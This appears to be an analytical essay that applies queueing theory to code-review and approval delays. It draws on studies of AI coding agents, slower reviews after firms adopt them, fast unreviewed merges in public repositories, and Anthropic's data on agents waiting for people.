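| Mean wait | 90 min | 4 min | 120 min | 120 min |
| Total delay | 100 min | 9 min | 130 min | 125 min |
| Waiting's share | 90% | 45% | 92% | 96% |

For the congested reviewer, halving the review time also halves utilisation, to 45%. The formula gives a wait of 0.45/0.55 × 5, or about 4 minutes. The total delay falls by 91%, even though reading was only a tenth of it. For the reviewer who checks every four hours, halving the review time cuts the total delay by 4%. Checking every two hours instead would shorten the wait for each request by an hour. More frequent checks wouldn't help the congested reviewer, who is already checking all the time.

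In the simple congestion model, reading makes up a fraction 1 − u of the delay, where u is utilisation, and a small cut in review time reduces the delay by 1/(1 − u) times as large a percentage. Shortening reviews therefore has a larger proportional effect when reading is a smaller share of the delay. At 90% utilisation, reading is only 10% of the delay, but a 1% cut in review time shortens the delay by about 10%. With four-hourly checks, the percentage cut is instead multiplied by reading's share, so the same 1% cut shortens the delay by less than 0.1%.

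To choose between faster reviews and more frequent checks, one therefore needs to know what the reviewer was doing while requests waited, not just that requests spent 90% of their time waiting. The calculation for the congested reviewer assumes that authors don't submit more requests when reviews get faster, and that the 5-minute reviews catch the same problems.

### Saving time on each task while lengthening the queue

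AI might be expected to relieve a congested team by saving time on each task. Bartolucci and Vivo show how it could lengthen the wait instead. In their model, people either do a task by hand or check a draft that an AI has produced. Checking misses some errors, and these come back as rework for the same people. The human time for a task is therefore

T = r + M × W

where r is the time spent checking, W is the time the rework takes, and M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not. Most tasks are quick, but a few take very long, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula penalises this kind of variation.

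In the paper's numerical example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, with a c² of 0.10. Checking an AI draft takes 30 minutes, but an error escapes in 15% of cases and takes an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes to fix. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25.

If a task arrives every two hours on average, utilisation is 50% by hand and 42.5% with AI. The mean waits are

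By hand: 0.5/0.5 × 1.10/2 × 60 = 33 minutes

With AI: 0.425/0.575 × 2.25/2 × 51 = 42 minutes

AI saves 9 minutes of human time per task but adds 9 minutes to the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. It disappears as the team gets busier, because reducing utilisation then shortens the wait more.

| Tasks per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
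|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min | 93 min | 93 min |
| 0.76 | 105 min | 105 min | 165 min | 156 min |
| 0.9 | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

Bartolucci and Vivo compare the waits, which are shorter with AI only above 0.76 tasks per hour. The last two columns add the human work to the waits. This total is longer with AI only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks per hour, and by little more than a minute at most, so the example gives little reason to worry about total time. The effect could be serious if rework were rarer but took much longer. With the same 51-minute average and a c² of 3, the total at half a task per hour would be 126 minutes, compared with 93 by hand.

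The parameters are illustrative, not measured, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. The model also adds rework to the task's original visit, whereas in practice a faulty change might come back weeks later and rejoin the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the effect is not specific to AI. Outsourcing or delegating to junior staff could produce the same mix of quick tasks and occasional long repairs.

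If a team has more work than it can do by hand, AI can make the queue stable, but only if checking and rework together take less human time than the manual task. At 1.1 tasks per hour, the team in the example would need 66 minutes of work per hour to do everything by hand. It would have to send at least 61% of tasks through AI to keep up. Above about 1.18 tasks per hour, even sending every task through AI would not be enough.

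### Why busy reviewers may check less

So far the checking time has been fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose it after a quick look at each draft. More checking makes it less likely that an error escapes, but it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer picks r to minimise

θr + Kpe^(−κr)

Here p is the chance that the draft contains an error, K is the loss from an uncaught error, and κ is how fast checking finds errors. θ is the loss from using an hour of the reviewer's time, which rises with congestion. The best policy is to check a draft only if p is above θ/(κK), and to check riskier drafts for longer.

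In one example, κ and K are both 2 and θ is 0.426, so the reviewer checks drafts with at least an 11% chance of error. Then risky drafts, which take more time to check and fix, become more common. The queue grows and θ rises to 1.316, so the reviewer checks only drafts with at least a 33% chance of error. A draft with a 30% chance of error now gets no checking instead of 31 minutes, and one with a 40% chance gets 6 minutes instead of 40.

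This is rational in that it minimises the total cost of delay and errors for a given K. If customers or another team bear part of the cost of an escaped error, a reviewer who counts only their own team's costs will check too little. The same behaviour means that a shorter review can be a sign of congestion, which may be why WebKit's reviewers with the longest queues accepted more patches.

Measuring both parts of the delay is a partial safeguard against rushed reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each one. If waits grow while review times shrink, reviewers may be rushing. The paper also recommends slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch, which review time can't show.

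### Several reviewers and a deadline

When several reviewers share a queue, a request waits only if all of them are busy. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed system for enforcing rules on AI agents as they run, uses the standard formula for this case:

Q = P / (nm − a)

There are n reviewers, each able to complete m requests per minute, and a is the number of requests that arrive per minute. P is the probability that all the reviewers are busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times are exponentially distributed. For two reviewers, P is b²/(2 + b), where b = a/m is the average number of reviewers at work.

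When two reviewers have separate queues, 10-minute reviews and 90% utilisation, requests wait an average of 90 minutes. If the reviewers share one queue, b is 1.8 and P is 85%, and the average wait falls to 43 minutes. This assumes that whoever is free takes the next request at once. Meta's trial of named reviewers suggests that this doesn't always happen when a whole team is responsible.

Besanson compares the mean wait with an action's reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo it without growing costs. If the wait is longer, human oversight comes too late to be effective, and the organisation has to add reviewers, change the rule that sends actions to them, or block the action. Besanson also requires the system to refuse any action that nobody reviews in time. One suggested change is to tighten the rule so that it refers actions to a person earlier, but according to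 Besanson this also sends more requests and lengthens the queue.

In a worked example, an agent wants to place a purchase order of at least €50,000. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and refuses it if no decision arrives. Since the agent hasn't placed the order yet, there is nothing to undo, and the ten minutes are a deadline for the decision. The test applies more literally to actions that a person reviews after the agent has taken them.

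A mean wait below ten minutes doesn't ensure that most orders get a decision in time. Suppose decisions take 2 minutes on average and 24 orders arrive per hour. One manager would be busy 80% of the time, and the mean wait would be 8 minutes, which passes the test. But 37% of orders would take more than ten minutes, including the decision itself. The true share of refusals would be somewhat lower, because orders that time out leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. With a second manager, the mean wait falls to 23 seconds and only about 1% of orders miss the deadline. A better test would use the share of requests decided within the window.

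The formula also doesn't account for the hours when no manager is working. If managers work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and the agent places orders around the clock, about three-quarters of the orders will arrive when nobody can answer within ten minutes. The system will refuse those orders no matter how many managers work during the day. No wait in the request log would exceed ten minutes, so anyone measuring the delay would also have to count the refusals.

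## Reviews of code written by AI agents

Coding agents give reviewers more code to read, and its author sometimes can't explain it. Either problem could lengthen both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself. Reviews have become slower at companies that adopted agents. Yet in public repositories, agents' pull requests often merge much faster than people's, in many cases because nobody reviews them.

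### Slower reviews after firms adopt agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events come from tools such as GitHub, Google Calendar and Jira, where teams track planned work as "issues".

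The firms adopted agents at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences design. This design compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted agents or never did. If average review time rises from 20 to 33 hours at the adopters and from 20 to 22 hours at the others, the estimated effect is an increase of 11 hours.

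The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the security checks, legal approval and trials before a purchase take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would be wrong if firms tended to tighten their review rules at about the time they adopted agents.

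After adoption, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of resolved issues did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues are a measure of finished work. Chen and Stratton also looked for signs that issues had become bigger, which would hide a rise in output, and found none.

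Reviews slowed down at the same time. The average time from a pull request's submission to its merge rose by 49%, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes a news report on the paper. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13%, while the average size of a pull request did not change significantly.

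A November version of the paper extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Its main estimates, which Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, are mostly larger than the earlier version's.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
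| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Submission to merge | +49% | n/a |
| Submission to approval | n/a | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | n/a | +59.9% |
| "Active review" | n/a | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version gave as the maximum. Agents may therefore have started to increase the amount of finished work, though by much less than they increase the number of pull requests.

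All of these figures are averages for the whole firm. They include pull requests that people wrote without an agent, so they don't measure how long agents' pull requests take.

### Waiting, reading or extra rounds

The 49% figure covers all the time between submission and merge, including waiting, reading, the author's revisions and any gap after approval. The November version measures time only until approval, so it matches elapsed approval time more closely. It also gives separate estimates for two phases.

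Those phases are less informative than their names suggest. The wait for a reviewer presumably ends with the first recorded review, so it includes some reading time. Woodruff doesn't define "active review". GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer starts reading, and calendars and Jira are unlikely to show it, so "active review" is probably not reading time in the sense of Meta's Eyeball Time. It may well be the time from the first review to approval, which would include the author's time and any later waits.

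If all three estimates cover the same pull requests, the two phases also can't add up to the time from submission to approval, because a total can't grow by 56.1% when both of its parts grow by more than 58%.

Extra rounds of review explain some of the slowdown. Suppose a pull request takes three times as long if the reviewer requests changes. Raising the share of such pull requests from 13% to 25% would then raise the average time by 19%. Pull requests with requested changes would have to take nearly ten times as long as the rest to account for the full 49% increase.

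The longer wait for a reviewer is better evidence that queues have grown, because the wait comes before any rework on that pull request. Rework on other pull requests could still lengthen the wait by keeping reviewers busy, as in the rework model of the previous section.

### Why reviews slowed down

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can create a bottleneck by increasing the amount of code and by lowering the quality of what reaches reviewers. Pipeline Mag argues that lower quality is the more likely cause, because pull requests didn't get bigger but reviewers sent more of them back. If so, according to the article, adding reviewers may be the wrong remedy.

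More reviewers would shorten the queue even if each pull request needed more repair and took up more of their time, but finding them is difficult. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of reviews in the data came from someone already familiar with the code. Slashdot reports that the share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%, so firms did spread the work somewhat.

Reviewers may also have become stricter without any fall in quality. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after outages caused by AI-generated code, their company began to require a senior engineer's approval for such code. Pipeline Mag reports that only one senior engineer could approve changes on this person's project, and looked at the work about once a week. That schedule alone means an average wait of about three and a half days, even for perfect code, as with a weekly approval board. This is one of 21 interviews, so it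 doesn't show how common such rules are.

Woodruff views the slowdown favourably, as a sign that reviewers are catching problems. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, which would fit that view if agents' drafts had more faults than earlier drafts. But it would also fit if the drafts were no worse and reviewers had become more cautious. Bug reports can also miss serious outages.

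Another possibility is that authors now submit work earlier. An engineer who used to test a change before requesting a review may now submit the agent's first attempt and finish it during the review. Change requests, comments and elapsed time would all rise, even if the finished code and the reviewer's response time stayed the same.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increases coding activity more than software releases, which provides some independent support for the idea of a bottleneck. According to Pipeline Mag, autonomous agents increased commits (saved changes to code) by 240% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in general, so their result isn't specific to code review.

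### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. They don't name the company, but it is presumably Microsoft, where three of them work and the fourth was an intern. The survey ran in July and August 2026.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. That is more than the four-hour average from earlier research at Microsoft, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The survey went only to people who had recently commented in a repository, and about 9% of them responded. People also often misjudge how many hours they spend on a task.

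Even 10 hours of reviewing is only a quarter of a 40-hour week. In the simple queueing model of the previous section, a reviewer who spent that share of their time on 10-minute reviews, and always put them before other work, would keep a request waiting about 3 minutes on average. If waits are much longer than that, most of the extra time must come from other work, absence or uneven workloads. Congestion may be a problem for people like the interviewees, who had some of the heaviest review loads. One of them wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

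The survey also asked how reviewing had changed since people began writing code with AI.

| Problem | More often or worse | Less often or better |
|---|---|---|
| Changes too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Author unable to explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
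| Extra time needed to understand poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% |
| Author's revisions didn't address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| Description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

These answers suggest that larger changes and authors who can't explain them should lengthen active review, while pressure to hurry should shorten it. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The survey did not measure minutes per pull request, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

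Respondents said that revisions ignored their comments less often than before, which is a reason to doubt that ignored comments explain the extra rounds of review. But some interviewees had the opposite experience. One described trying to coach an author's AI through review comments until it became clear that the AI couldn't make the change properly.

Some interviewees said reviews were also taking longer to arrive. One of them could produce five pull requests a day but then had to handle comments, restart automated builds and monitor each request. Part of that delay is time the author spends on these tasks, which a faster reviewer wouldn't remove.

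### AI reviewers and the human queue

In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviews, and 68% of those who answered a question about speed said it made them faster. But people who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

Newman and colleagues think that people with more to review are more likely to turn to AI, so AI reviewing doesn't necessarily cause the difficulty. But if AI shortened the queue a lot, its users would probably have found it easier to keep up, unless they started with much heavier loads.

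AI review might also fail to reduce people's work because a reviewer may have to check the AI's comments as well as the code. Of respondents who had encountered AI comments, 89% said they checked whether these were valid or relevant. A person may also still have to approve the change, even if an AI has found every fault.

Slashdot reports that about 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments. According to GitHub's own figures, cited in *Agentic Code Review*, more than one in five reviews involve an agent. None of these figures shows how often AI removed the need for a human reviewer.

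*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Ten months later, merged pull requests per person had nearly doubled. Demand for reviews outgrew capacity, and much of the reviewing shifted from people to automated tools. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, though some faults take longer to appear.

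*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares projects that adopted AI reviewers in different ways. From the period before language models to the period of AI agents, review time fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 days in those that adopted agents rapidly. Review time did not change significantly in projects that adopted language models early, even though AI took part in more than 90% of their pull requests.

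Dividing by lines of code makes these results hard to interpret as delays. If a 40-line change takes a day, the rate is 25 days per thousand lines. An 80-line change that also takes a day has half that rate, although its author waits just as long. Pull requests do seem to be growing in some vendor data. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* reports that the average rose from 42 lines to 72.

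Vendor surveys suggest a shortage of reviewers, but they measure opinions. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote.

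### Merges within minutes in public repositories

Public repositories give a very different impression. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* analyses pull requests from AIDev, a dataset covering five coding agents on GitHub. The paper's merge times come from a subset of 33,596 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks).

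Of the pull requests that merged, 57.7% merged within six minutes. The share was 80% among those that drew no review or comment. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

Unreviewed merges can make agents' pull requests appear to merge far faster than people's, even if reviewers treat both alike. Suppose reviewed pull requests take a median of six hours to merge, whoever wrote them, and unreviewed ones take one minute. If 60% of agents' pull requests skip review but only 10% of people's do, the overall median is one minute for agents and more than five hours for people.

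Agents' pull requests skip review more often than people's. In repositories that received both kinds, 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex finished about ten times as fast as people's, but it measures the time from creation to closure and combines reviewed and unreviewed pull requests. The paper cautions that the speed may be due to a lack of scrutiny.

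Restricting the comparison to pull requests with a review or comment helps, but the 2.2 hours still don't measure human review, because the comment could have come from a bot or the author. The records also end on 30 July 2025, within hours of the last pull request's creation. A pull request that an agent opened on 29 July counts as merged only if it merged within about a day, so the sample leaves out some slow cases.

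Someone may have read the code even when a pull request is merged without a recorded review. A developer might spend 20 minutes checking an agent's work before opening the pull request, then merge it after one minute. GitHub would show a one-minute delay and no review. Owners or members of the repository started the agent for 43.8% of agents' pull requests, but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones.

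Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests are independently reviewed more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not.

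Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for people's pull requests. The six-minute figure predates most of this decline, so it is probably a poor guide to current practice. If developers now review agents' work much as they review one another's, the gap in merge times should have narrowed.

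The evidence on review rounds and comments in public repositories differs from the evidence from companies. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion on agents' pull requests than on people's, even per line of code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people in popular Python projects, and found that most differences in the changes, their review and their integration were small in practice. Comparing only merged pull requests leaves out those that reviewers sent back until the author gave up.

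### Why companies and public repositories differ

One likely reason is that many companies require a second person's approval, while the owner of a public repository can often merge an agent's work alone. How long a pull request takes to resolve does depend heavily on the repository. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* attributes about two-fifths of the variation in resolution times for agents' pull requests to differences between repositories, after accounting for features such as the pull request's size, its task and the agent that wrote it.

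Written rules about AI explain little of this, because only 7 of 316 repositories had such a rule in force when an agent opened a pull request. Unwritten habits and general approval requirements may matter more, but the study did not measure them directly.

The tasks also differ. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly use agents for repetitive, well-defined work, which should be easier to approve. Merge rates also differed between agents in their data, with 90% of Codex's pull requests merged but only 38% of those from Devin, which is made by Cognition. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so pooled results mostly describe how people use Codex.

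LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from more than 4,800 organisations. Its data suggest that agents' pull requests wait longer for a reviewer than people's. Hyrax (2026) reports that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long to be picked up, while *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks* (2026) gives 5.3 times for agents' pull requests. The two figures may cover different categories of AI-written code.

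Selection could also explain some of this gap. Hyrax reports that the 75th percentile of size was 408 lines for agents' pull requests and 157 for unassisted ones, and large changes got slower first feedback at Google long before agents were in use. Reviewers may also put off pull requests they expect to reject. Only 32.7% of the AI-written pull requests in LinearB's data were accepted, compared with 77% of agents' pull requests in the Python projects.

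The studies also measure different things. Chen and Stratton estimate how the average for all of a firm's pull requests changes after adoption, while the public studies compare agents' pull requests with people's. Agents' own pull requests could merge quickly while the extra work slows everyone else's. An average can also rise because of a few very slow reviews, even if most pull requests merge within minutes.

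### Is reading becoming a larger share of the delay?

Reviewers may be spending more hours a week on reviews even if reading doesn't take up a larger share of each delay. The November estimates from Chen and Stratton allow two rough calculations of how that share has changed.

The first interpretation takes "active review" literally, as time spent reviewing. By this measure, reviewing time grew by 58.5% and the time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%, so reviewing's share of the delay would hardly change. For example, a share of 10% before would become 10.2% afterwards.

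The second calculation uses Woodruff's report that review labour rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by about 6%. If reviewing had taken up 10% of the delay, its share would fall to 6.8% with delays 56.1% longer.

Woodruff doesn't say whether review labour means hours of reviewing, but if it does, the second calculation is probably the better guide. If reviewers had spent 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, their total hours would have more than doubled. That is a good reason to think much of the increase in "active review" came from waiting and revisions. Both calculations combine separate estimates, each with its own margin of error, and the initial 10% is only an illustration.

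LinearB's figures also suggest that reviewing makes up a smaller share of the delay for agents' pull requests. If an unassisted pull request waits 5 hours and takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing is 6% of the total. An agent's pull request that waits 4.6 times as long would wait 23 hours. Even if review time grew in proportion to size, to 52 minutes, reviewing would be under 4% of the total.

Reviewing's share of the delay could still rise among changes that people continue to review. If teams let AI approve the simple changes, the rest will take people longer to read on average. Each may also get a reviewer sooner, because fewer requests will be in the queue.

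## Anthropic: agents waiting for an answer in mid-task

An agent that stops in the middle of a task is usually waiting for the person directing it, not for a colleague to review finished code. In an October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, Anthropic found that its employees' agents spent about 80% of the time in employee-directed sessions waiting for a person. That figure includes a good deal of waiting unrelated to approval.

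### The sessions behind the figure

*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the study's sources as personnel records, agents' usage logs, calendars, Slack threads, hiring managers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. An interactive session is one that an individual employee directs. Anthropic also runs autonomous sessions, which it counts separately.

By August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisations, the ratio was 19 to 1. *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, explains that three agents working for an hour each count as three hours and that the employees' hours are an estimate. It also warns that six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output.

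Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports the 80% as a share of elapsed time in Claude sessions. In the article's summary line, it is a share of session "delays", which would be a different measure, but Dominguez also describes it as a share of the session.

### What counts as waiting for a person

An agent can be waiting for permission, for an answer, or for its next instruction after finishing its work. Only a wait for permission is a wait for approval. Someone may also have lost interest in the task and left the session open. Describing idle time as waiting for a person leaves unclear whether such a session counts as idle until somebody closes it or only until some cutoff.

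The cutoff could matter a lot. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes in each of ten sessions. In nine of them, it also waits for 30 minutes, so it is idle for half of that time. Its user leaves the tenth open from 17:00 to 8:30 the next morning. Including that session raises the overall idle share from 50% to 80%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on why agents stop. It studies how people use the company's models, including in Claude Code, its coding agent. The study used Claude to classify why Claude stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

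| Why Claude stopped itself | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

If every stop led to an equally long wait, approvals would account for 11% of idle time, or about 9% of session time in the October study. This estimate is rough because the February study covers Claude Code's users in general and counts stops rather than minutes. The 11% may also leave out the product's automatic permission prompts, which appear whether or not Claude stops on its own.

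Agents also wait while people decide what they want. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry them out. A user who takes ten minutes to plan the next step adds ten minutes of idle time, even though no request is waiting for approval.

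Agents can be slow even without human delay. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. Another Claude session approved their plans and merged their work. The model was active for only 26% of the time. The other 74% was spent on tests, builds and other tool use, or idle while an agent waited for its next message. Counting all of that 74% as waiting for a person would give a figure close to Anthropic's, even though an AI did the approving.

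### Absence or reading

The 80% includes both the time when nobody is attending to an agent and the time when somebody is reading its output. The invented cases below all have the same idle share.

| Situation | Agent works | Nobody attends to it | Person reads and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a long answer to read | 2 min | 0 min | 8 min |
| One agent whose user is mostly doing other work | 2 min | 7 min | 1 min |
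| Five agents sharing a user who attends to each in turn | 2 min | 6 min | 2 min |

In the last case, the user never leaves the desk. Each agent works for two minutes and then waits for six, because the user spends eight minutes on the other four agents, two minutes on each.

Short turns can easily lead to a high idle share. The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds. If the user then spends three minutes reading the result and typing a reply, the agent is idle 80% of the time, and the user is working for all of that idle time.

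But this can't explain most of the idle hours at Anthropic. If the six agent hours per employee hour exclude idle time, an idle share of 80% implies 30 hours of session time per employee hour, 24 of them idle. An employee who did nothing but attend to waiting agents, one at a time, could cover only one of those 24 hours, so nobody would be attending to the agent for at least 23 of them, or about 96% of the idle time.

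If the six hours include idle time, the agents are idle for 4.8 of them. The employee could cover one hour, which leaves 3.8 hours unattended. That is still 79% of idle time and 63% of all session time.

Both calculations assume that the two published figures cover the same sessions, and that the 80% is a share of total hours, not an average across sessions. The estimate of employees' hours could also be too low. But even in the second calculation, the actual hours would have to be 2.4 times the estimate before people could be attending to agents for half of the idle time.

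Most of the idle hours were therefore probably unattended. They count as queue waiting time only if the agent was waiting for an answer to a request, and the published figures don't show how often it was.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long one person would need to read everything their agents write in a week. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), they assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model produces. The last two columns below use those assumptions and a 40-hour week.

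| Department | Reading time | Share of working week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 h | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 h | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 h | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 h | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

An engineer couldn't read it all in a week, even without sleeping, because a week has only 168 hours. Reading for one eight-hour day a week would cover about 2% of it. In finance, reading at 270 words a minute would bring the total down to about 40 hours, but engineers would need to read at 2,650 words a minute to reach the same total.

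These figures measure the volume of text, not how long it should take to review. Code contains fewer ordinary words per token than prose, but it is often slower to read. Much of the output, such as routine tests that another program runs, may also need no human reader. Still, the estimate shows that engineers leave most of their agents' output unread, so when they approve work they must often rely on summaries, tests or other agents' checks.

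### Managing agents

Dominguez reports that "meta-work", meaning work on running the agents, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It includes writing specifications for jobs that involve several agents, building monitors, and setting one agent to review another. Hochstein puts the share at 29% in infrastructure, the department with the most meta-work.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. That is probably a misreading, because a session can last anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. Still, IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which 20% of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks themselves to managing several Claudes.

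One engineer complained that agents present every request as equally urgent. If a user can't tell which requests are quick to answer, short ones may wait behind long ones. Suppose one agent needs a permission that takes ten seconds to give, and another needs the user to read for half an hour. Giving the permission first delays the second agent by ten seconds, while doing the reading first delays the first agent by half an hour.

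Meetings also keep people from answering. The median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year ago, and technical staff without managerial duties spend 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to the company's growth.

### How people approve and interrupt

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for every action. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%.

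More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also mentions the possibility that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The most experienced group also used the agent unusually often. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start.

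Automatic approval removes the wait for permission, but an agent that asks a question must still wait for the answer. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Longer turns may also lengthen each wait, because users are more likely to leave the screen during a long turn and may then not notice when the agent stops. The 99.9th percentile for turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

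Anthropic timed Claude's turns but does not report how long people took to answer permission prompts. The turn times could include some of that delay, because the study's definition doesn't make clear whether a turn ends at a permission prompt or continues through it.

A measured response time would also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click "approve" many times stop paying attention to what they are approving. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't show that people were careless. But if people approve without reading, active review time falls almost to zero and nearly all of the delay is waiting, so a high share of waiting time is weak evidence that review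 is working well.

### Whether idle agents matter

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures and complex systems, objects that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an employee, who draws a salary even when idle, an agent probably costs little while it waits, and its user can start another one in the meantime.

The reading estimates strengthen this objection. If agents never waited and kept writing at the same rate, they could produce five times as much text, and an engineer would need 2,120 hours instead of 424 to read a week's output. The company might gain little from the extra work if nobody had time to check or use it.

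Anthropic's productivity figures don't resolve the objection either. Dominguez reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, though he trusts this number least of any in the study. A better test compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who kept their old tools. Output rose after adoption, and engineers removed or reverted agent-written code no more often than handwritten code. This is decent evidence that agents help engineers produce more code, but not that they would help more if they waited less. According to IT之家, the company concedes that more code isn't the same as better code or business results.

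Hochstein is right that a high idle share isn't a problem in itself. But a wait can do harm, for instance when an agent stops halfway through repairing a service that customers can't use. The 80% includes both such cases and forgotten experiments. To work out how much harm the waiting does, Anthropic would need to know how long each request waited and whether anyone needed the result sooner.

### A company studying itself

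According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had raised a similar concern about an earlier study, pointing out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Describing agents as so productive that people can't keep up with them would serve that interest.

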